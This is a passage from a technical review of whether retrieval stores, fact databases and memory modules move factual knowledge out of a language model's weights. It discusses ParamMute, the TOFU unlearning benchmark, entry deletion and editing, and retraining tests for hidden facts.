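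Substitution may have a different effect when it starts at the beginning of training. *Knowledgeless Language Models* includes a model trained on text with each name replaced by a random name of the same type. Given retrieved passages, it scored 38.1 on Natural Questions, compared with 35.7 for the standard model and 44.9 for the model trained with placeholders. The paper gives no closed-book score for the random-name model, so we can't tell how many facts it learned.

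Fine-tuning on altered passages trains a model to ignore the facts in its weights when a passage contradicts them, but it doesn't specifically train the model to forget those facts. If someone then deletes the passage, the old answer can come back. The training also teaches the model to answer from false passages, including those that get into a real store by mistake.

### Switching off layers

Huang and colleagues' own method, ParamMute, starts from the hypothesis that feed-forward blocks hold most of a model's facts. They compared answers that agreed with the evidence to answers that contradicted it, and measured what share of the units in each block was active. In layers 20 to 29, more units were active when the answer contradicted the evidence. They picked the eight layers with the largest difference and scaled down their activations:

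$$\text{FFN}(\mathbf{x}) = \left(\lambda\, \sigma(\mathbf{K}\mathbf{x})\right)^\top \mathbf{V}.$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the hidden state, $\mathbf{K}$ and $\mathbf{V}$ are the block's two weight matrices, and $\sigma$ is the activation function applied to the result of the first. With $\lambda = 1$ the block works normally. Huang and colleagues set $\lambda = 0$, which switches off all the units in the eight blocks, not just those involved in a particular fact. They then fine-tuned the model in this state, so a user can't simply turn on ParamMute in an existing model.

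To see how this changed the model's use of its two sources, they measured perplexity on the correct answers. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a lower value means the model assigns the answer a higher probability.

| Model | Without the passage | With the passage |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 28.4 | 7.4 |
| Eight blocks off | 261.9 | 46.9 |
| Eight blocks off, then fine-tuning | Infinite | 1.6 |

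Switching off the blocks multiplied perplexity by about nine when the model was not given the passage, which Huang and colleagues interpret as less reliance on memory. But perplexity also rose about sixfold when the model had the passage and only had to read the answer, so much of the increase looks like general damage. The original model also consistently remembered a wrong answer to each of these questions, so high perplexity on the right answer is weak evidence that the model no longer remembers the wrong one.

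The infinite value follows from the fine-tuning. One part of its loss is

$$\left[\gamma - \log P(y \mid q, c) + \log P(y \mid q)\right]_+,$$

where $y$ is the right answer, $q$ the question, $c$ the passage, $\gamma$ a chosen margin, and the subscript means that negative values count as zero. The model can lower this loss by making the answer more likely with the passage or less likely without it. In effect, the training rewards the model for failing a closed-book test. If it then fails one, this shows that the training reached its goal, but the fact could still be in the weights.

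Suppression seems to contribute less than fine-tuning. On the six question sets, the original model answered from memory 10.9% of the time on average. Fine-tuning alone lowered this to 7.0%, and adding suppression lowered it to 6.2%. The choice of layers seems to matter, because switching off random layers instead gave 7.2%.

### Keeping the training data apart

Another approach is to restrict which text the backbone trains on. *SILO Language Models* (2023) does this for legal reasons. It trains the backbone only on text with permissive licences and puts restricted text in a datastore that the model searches when in use. Removing a document from the datastore removes the model's only access to it. However, the backbone may still have learned some of the document's facts from other text, since a date of birth in a copyrighted biography, for example, probably also appears in some freely licensed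 text.

In FlexOlmo (2025), each data owner trains a separate expert module on their own text, and anyone can run the combined model without a particular module. Leaving out a module withdraws its whole collection, but not a single fact within it, because the module stores its knowledge in trained weights.

Two related designs attach a trained memory to a frozen backbone. In *MLP Memory*, Wei, Cao and colleagues (2025) started with a datastore that lists the hidden state and next token for every position in a large body of text. To predict a token, a retriever finds the most similar hidden states and combines the tokens that followed them into a prediction. This works, but a datastore for 5 billion tokens takes up about 40 terabytes, so they trained a network with 1 billion parameters, about 4 gigabytes, to predict the retriever's output directly. *Memory Decoder at Scale* (Wei, Cao and colleagues,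 2026) used whole language models as memories, with up to 6.9 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens of training.

Both designs mix the two outputs at the end:

$$p(y) = (1-\alpha)\, p_{\text{backbone}}(y) + \alpha\, p_{\text{memory}}(y).$$

Setting $\alpha = 0$ restores the original model exactly. The backbone never adapted to the memory, so none of the drop can come from disruption. If the original backbone serves as the storeless model, $R$ equals $B$, so the drop equals the benefit and offloading is zero. For a backbone with 2.8 billion parameters, a memory of the same size raised TriviaQA accuracy from 8.3% to 17.1%, and removing it would lower accuracy by the same 8.8 points.

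The result changes if the storeless model must match the combined size of the backbone and memory. A 410-million-parameter backbone averaged 29.9 on 17 tests alone and 37.3 with the largest memory. A single model with 6.9 billion parameters, nearly as many as the backbone and memory combined, scored 36.3. By that comparison, only 1.0 of the 7.5 points gained is benefit, and the other 6.4 would count as offloading (the parts don't add up because of rounding). But no facts moved out of the backbone, which scored lower because it was small. The large memory also started as a copy of the 6.9-billion-parameter model, so it held some knowledge before memory training began.

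The frozen backbone also limits what a change to the memory can achieve. Suppose the backbone gives an outdated answer a probability of 0.9, a new memory gives the updated answer 0.9, and neither gives the other's answer any probability. The model favors the updated answer only if $\alpha$ is above 0.5. Below that, it keeps giving the old answer even though the memory is on and holds the new one.

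Separate memories work best for material that the backbone hasn't learned. Adding a memory trained on biology raised a 14-billion-parameter model's score on a biology benchmark from 4.0 to 22.0, and removing the memory would return it to 4.0. Given the start of a training example, the memory reproduced the next 16 tokens exactly in 49.7% of cases, compared with 42.4% for a model trained on the same text in the ordinary way. Although the whole memory is easy to remove, removing a single fact from it is as hard as removing one from any other network.

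### What an ablation could prove about each method

With any of these methods, a right answer that is hard to guess still shows that the backbone holds the fact. What wrong answers could prove depends on the training:

| Method | What wrong answers with the store off could mean | A test that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Masked loss | The backbone lacks the fact, or can't give it without a lookup | Forbid lookups and compare fluent answers with a standard model's |
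| Placeholders | The backbone never connected the fact to the name | Leave the real names in the questions |
| Altered passages | The model lacked the fact before, or the fine-tuning disrupted recall | Compare closed-book scores before and after the fine-tuning |
| Layers switched off | The training suppressed the answer | Switch the layers back on |
| Separate training data | The fact was only in the restricted text, or the backbone failed to learn it elsewhere | Search the permitted text for the fact |
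| Separately trained memory | The original backbone couldn't answer either | None needed: the score is known before the memory is added |

A short period of retraining could help distinguish missing facts from suppressed ones. A researcher would take 1,000 facts that the model fails to give without its store, train it on 500 of them as plain questions and answers, and test it on the other 500. If the model then gets many of those right, its weights probably held them all along. The same retraining on a model that never saw any of the facts would show how much of the improvement comes from better guessing. For a model with masked loss or switched-off layers, this test would give much stronger evidence about whether the weights hold the facts than a low score alone.

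## Deleting and editing single entries

Deleting one entry from a store ablates one fact. It tests the claim that removing an entry removes the knowledge, which matters most to people who want control over what a model knows. Zhao and colleagues make this claim for their fact database, writing that "forgetting reduces to deleting entries". But deletion does not change the weights, and it removes the fact from the whole system only if the backbone never learned it and no other entry leads to it.

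### Two hundred invented authors

*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tests methods that make a model forget part of its training data. GPT-4 wrote profiles of 200 fictional authors, with 20 questions and answers about each. A model first trains on all 4,000 pairs. A forgetting method is then meant to remove 2, 10 or 20 of the authors, and the resulting model should behave like a reference model trained only on the others.

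To compare the two models, Maini and colleagues compute a truth ratio for each question $q$ about the removed authors:

$$R_{\text{truth}} = \frac{\text{average over wrong answers } \hat{a} \text{ of } P(\hat{a} \mid q)^{1/|\hat{a}|}}{P(\tilde{a} \mid q)^{1/|\tilde{a}|}}.$$

Here $\tilde{a}$ is a reworded version of the right answer, and the exponents correct for the length of each answer. For example, one question is what genre Carmen Montenegro mainly writes in. A model that has retained this fact gives "historical fiction" a much higher probability than "romance", so the ratio is low. A statistical test then compares the truth ratios of the two models, and its p-value is the forget quality. A model that writes gibberish can also get a high p-value, because it gives right and wrong answers equally low probabilities. Maini and colleagues therefore also report model utility, which combines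 scores on the remaining authors, real authors and general facts.

Zhao and colleagues used the version of TOFU in which the model must forget 10 authors, or 5% of the data. They taught Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, to use lookups by training it on annotated Wikipedia text, and then trained it on annotated TOFU answers. They built the database from the same annotations, so every tested fact should have had an entry. To make the model forget, they deleted the ten authors' entries. They compared this with several other methods, including NPO, a leading method that trains the weights away from the unwanted answers.

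| Model | Utility | Forget quality (p-value) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on all the authors | 0.60 | $1.3 \times 10^{-13}$ |
| Reference model, never saw the ten authors | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| GradDiff, an older forgetting method | 0.53 | $1.9 \times 10^{-119}$ |
| NPO | 0.45 | 0.14 |
| Database model (1 billion parameters), entries deleted | 0.55 | 0.31 |
| Database model (382 million parameters), entries deleted | 0.43 | 0.70 |

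NPO and both database models pass the usual threshold of 0.05. NPO reduced utility by a quarter, while Zhao and colleagues report that deleting entries did not reduce their models' utility at all. This is the database's clearest advantage. Maini and colleagues found that further training to make a model forget some invented authors also damaged related knowledge, making the model much worse on other invented authors and somewhat worse on real ones. Deleting a row can't damage the weights in this way.

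GradDiff's p-value is lower than that of the model that had forgotten nothing. It is the lowest value possible with 200 questions, which means the two sets of truth ratios didn't overlap. The method presumably made the right answers far less likely than they would be for a model that had never seen them.

### What a p-value above 0.05 means

A p-value above 0.05 means that the test did not detect a difference from the reference model. It doesn't mean that there is none. For $n$ and $m$ truth ratios from the two models, the test finds the largest gap $D$ between their cumulative distributions and reports a difference at the 0.05 level only if

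$$D > 1.36\,\sqrt{\frac{n+m}{nm}}.$$

With 200 questions per model, the gap has to exceed 0.136 for a model to fail. Suppose a model had forgotten nine of the ten authors but remembered everything about the tenth, and otherwise matched the reference model exactly. Its answers would differ from the reference model's on 20 of the 200 questions, so the gap could be at most 0.10, and the model would pass.

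The p-value is also a poor way to rank methods that pass. By the same formula, p-values of 0.31 and 0.14 correspond to gaps of about 0.10 and 0.12, a difference of roughly four questions. Zhao and colleagues warn that likelihood-based scores, including the truth ratio, aren't directly comparable between their model and the others, because they compute their own model's scores on annotated text. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) found that forget quality also depends strongly on whether the test uses the original wording of the right answer or a paraphrase.

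The test may also be too lenient, because it treats the two sets of truth ratios as independent samples although both models answer the same questions. Some questions are easier to guess than others for any model, which makes the two distributions more similar. Maini and colleagues got p-values between 0.77 and 0.99 when they compared pairs of models that had never seen the authors in question. Successful forgetting should probably produce values in that range, and 0.31 is well below it, although the different scoring method could also explain this.

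### Why invented authors favour the store

GPT-4 invented Carmen Montenegro for the benchmark after the models' original training, so no model can have learned about her then. She appears in the database model's training data only in the annotated fine-tuning text, where the masked loss gives the model no training signal from the returned values. Every fact about her has a database entry, and no unannotated text, such as a newspaper article, mentions her genre. These conditions favor deletion, so if it failed here, it would be unlikely to work elsewhere.

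Real facts are different because a model may already have learned them without the database. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had trained on ordinary text before anyone attached a database to it, so it could very likely still give Napoleon's date of birth if his entry were deleted. The 382-million-parameter model is a fairer test because it used lookups from the start of its training, but its TOFU result also concerns invented people. For real facts, the better evidence is its score of 38.5% on T-REx with the database off. Deleting the entries for the facts it got right would not stop it from recalling them.

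Maini and colleagues chose invented authors so that they could control how often a model had seen each fact. They had in mind a private person who appears in only one Wikipedia article and wants a model to forget it. They doubt that forgetting a former president or a pop star has a clear meaning, since so many documents mention such people.

Their benchmark also removes everything about a person at once. Correcting or deleting a single database entry means forgetting one answer about someone while keeping the rest, a case they mention but leave for later work.

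### Duplicates and inferences

Zhao and colleagues' database has 54.6 million entries about 9.5 million entities and uses 8.5 million different relation names. That is about six entries per relation name, so the same relation must often appear under several names. An owner who deletes (Napoleon, Birth Date) may leave (Napoleon, Date of Birth) in place, or an entry under "Napoleon Bonaparte". Because the search accepts approximate matches, the model can find an entry even when it words the query differently, but it can also find a duplicate that the owner missed.

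Other entries can imply a deleted fact without repeating it. In one sample biography, the database returned "Japan national team" as the current team of the footballer Ko Itakura. Deleting an entry for his nationality would do little to hide it while the team entry remained. Similarly, an entry that names Donald Menzel as Elsa van Dien's thesis supervisor could have a counterpart that lists her among his students. Deletion also cannot hide which prefecture Kagoshima District is in, because the question contains the answer.

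A precise definition of removal shows how demanding the goal is. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, ask what would have happened if the fact had been different. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. If it had dated from 1949, a model that had truly lost this fact should have ended up with the same weights, apart from random variation in training. In symbols, if $Y$ is the answer and $\theta'$ the weights after removal, their mutual information should be zero:

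$$I(\theta'; Y) = 0.$$

A system with a store has to meet a stricter condition, because it can also draw on the remaining entries $E'$:

$$I\big((\theta', E'); Y\big) = 0.$$

For Itakura's nationality, this would mean deleting his team, probably his birthplace and perhaps his name, which few owners would want. A more practical goal is for the system to guess the deleted value no more often than a reader who knows only the remaining entries. A researcher could estimate that rate by giving those entries to a model whose training data never mentioned the person, and counting how often it guesses correctly.

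A deletion test on real facts therefore needs one run with lookups allowed and one with lookups forbidden, as in the audit by Raeesi and Roed. The facts should include some that a standard model of the same size knows, as in any test of offloading.

### Edits that change other answers

An edit has to do more than a deletion. If someone changes the entry for Anna's sister from Beth to Clara, the answer to "Where does Anna's sister work?" should change from Beth's workplace to Clara's, even though the workplace entries stay the same.

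A model with a fact database can handle this by chaining lookups. It looks up the sister, then the workplace of whoever the database returned. Zhao and colleagues tested their 382-million-parameter model on 1,000 questions of this kind from MQuAKE-Remastered, a collection of deliberately false edits. They first trained it to chain lookups on other questions from the collection, using the unedited database. With the edited database, 69.6% of its answers were correct according to the edits. The best earlier method they list, used with a model of about 7 billion parameters, reached 61.8%. They took the facts from the benchmark's own database, with no missing or badly worded entries, and describe the result as an upper bound. The remaining 30% could equally be due to bypass or broken chains of lookups. Running the same questions with the unedited database would help to distinguish the two.

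Niu studied the same problem in small networks trained on invented facts. The experiment compared the repeated three-layer backbone described earlier with an ordinary 12-layer backbone, each with and without a memory. Niu first located the part of each network that held a fact. In the networks with a memory, this was one row of weights in one of the memory's 128 experts. In the others, it was a set of columns in a feed-forward block. Niu changed those weights until the network gave a new answer to the direct question, then asked two-fact questions that depended on it. An answer to these counted only if it matched the new fact, not if it merely differed from the old answer.

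| Share of two-fact answers that followed the edit | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary backbone | 1.4% (0–3.3%) | 81.0% (71.3–95.5%) |
| Repeated backbone | 12.9% (3.9–29.7%) | 86.3% (77.8–91.9%) |

(The ranges cover five training runs of each design.)

The figures include only edits that had changed the direct answer, so failed edits can't explain the gap. All the direct edits succeeded in the networks without memory, but these networks still gave the old answers to the two-fact questions, or gave unrelated wrong ones.

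Niu's explanation is that the memory is addressable, meaning each fact has its own place where an edit can change it and later computation reads it again. In the repeated network with memory, one expert supplied 93–98% of what the memory returned for a fact. The network also read a fact from the same expert whether the fact answered a direct question or was the second step of a two-fact question. A network without such a place can learn one answer to the direct question and a separate answer to the two-fact question. As with duplicate rows in a database, an edit to one copy can then leave the other unchanged, but nobody can search the weights for the duplicate.

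Edits are more precise when the memory divides its facts more finely. When the memory had 13 experts instead of 128, each expert held about 3,000 facts instead of about 300, and the share of two-fact answers that followed the edit fell from 86% to 78%. Unlike editing one row of a fact database, these edits also affected other facts. About 1.5% of answers changed on a separate set of unrelated facts. Among facts in the same expert as the edited one, the share rose with their similarity to it, from about 5% to 50%. Rewriting all 320 rows of an expert instead of one made the edit no more effective, but changed 78–92% of the answers that depended on that expert.

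A successful edit also doesn't prove that the old fact is gone. Niu's repeated networks could still recall a third of all facts with their memory switched off. For those facts, the edited memory may only outweigh an old answer still in the backbone. Switching the memory off after the edit would show how many of the old answers return.

The networks are tiny and the facts are invented, and Niu doesn't claim that the result holds for models trained on ordinary text or for systems that retrieve documents. Niu also edited different weights in different designs, and looked much more closely at where facts are stored in the networks with memory than in those without.

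### Retraining on some of the removed facts

All the tests so far judge a model by its answers, but a model can fail to give an answer that its weights still hold. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for forgetting methods, criticizes methods that intervene only when the model runs and leave its weights unchanged, because they may suppress an answer without removing the underlying knowledge. Deleting a database entry also leaves the weights unchanged, so the same doubt applies.

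The retraining test described earlier, which Deeb and Roger developed for forgetting methods, is a stronger check. They retrain the model on four fifths of the supposedly removed facts and test it on the remaining fifth. The facts have to be independent, so that learning some of them doesn't help predict the others.

They applied this to Llama 3 8B and three forgetting methods. One raises the loss on the unwanted facts, another scrambles the network's hidden states when those facts come up, and the last trains the model on wrong answers. The facts included the years of major events in the 20th century. Each retraining used 628 multiple-choice questions and each test 157. Deeb and Roger then computed

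$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on withheld facts, treated model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy on withheld facts, original model after retraining}}.$$

For facts from the model's original training, the rate was at least 88% with all three methods whenever the method did little damage to the model's other abilities. So these methods had mostly hidden the facts rather than removing them.

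The recovery rate includes lucky guesses, and a model that knows nothing gets 25% of four-option questions right. If the original model scored 80%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 70.4%. Subtracting 25 points from both scores lowers the recovery rate to about 83%. This doesn't change the conclusion, but the correction matters much more for low recovery rates.

Facts learned in fine-tuning gave a different result. Deeb and Roger taught the model random years of birth for invented people, then made it forget those years. The recovery rate was below 35% for two of the three methods. A model that had never seen these people reached 31.2% after the same retraining, so retraining may have recovered almost none of the forgotten years. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes that are easy to reverse, and they warn that tests on such facts can make a forgetting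 method look better than it is. TOFU is a test of this kind, which is another reason not to assume its results apply to facts about Napoleon.

The check can also miss facts, because it works by undoing a general tendency to withhold answers, and a model might instead hide each fact separately, in a different part of the network. Deeb and Roger tried to create a hard case by training a model to withhold some people's birth years but not others'. This training lowered accuracy on the withheld years to 35%, and retraining brought it back to 83%. That is reassuring, but a low recovery rate is still weaker evidence that facts are gone than a high rate is that they remain.

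### The same check for a model with a store

Zhao and colleagues cite Deeb and Roger's work as evidence that forgetting is difficult for ordinary models. Their own TOFU experiments, however, test the database model only as it stands before and after deletion. It is unclear whether anyone has yet applied the retraining check to a model with a store. It would not be expensive for a model of this size:

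1. Choose about 800 independent facts from the training text, such as the years of events, that a standard model of the same size mostly knows. Delete every entry that states them.

2. Retrain the database model on four fifths of the facts as plain questions and answers, with lookups forbidden. Do the same with the standard model.

3. Test both on the remaining fifth, again with lookups forbidden. Small models handle multiple-choice questions badly, so it is better to check whether the model gives the right year a higher probability than three wrong ones.

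4. To find the guessing floor, repeat the retraining with invented events and random years. This misses what a model can infer from the wording of a real event, so the true floor may be somewhat higher.

One minus the offloading measure, computed from these scores, is the share of the standard model's knowledge that the database model's weights also hold. Suppose the standard model scores 70% and the floor is 30%. A database model that scored 62% would hold 80% of the standard model's knowledge, and deleting its entries would have removed very little. If it scored 34%, it would hold 10%. With 157 test questions and two different splits, each score has a margin of error of up to 5.5 points. The share would therefore be uncertain by roughly 20 percentage points, so the test could distinguish 80% from 10% but not 10% from zero.

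The retraining would also help explain the 0.11% that Raeesi and Roed found with retrieval off, because several hundred plain questions would give their model practice answering without a lookup. If its score on the withheld facts then stayed at the floor while the standard model's didn't, the facts most likely never reached its weights, since its training didn't reward suppressing individual facts.
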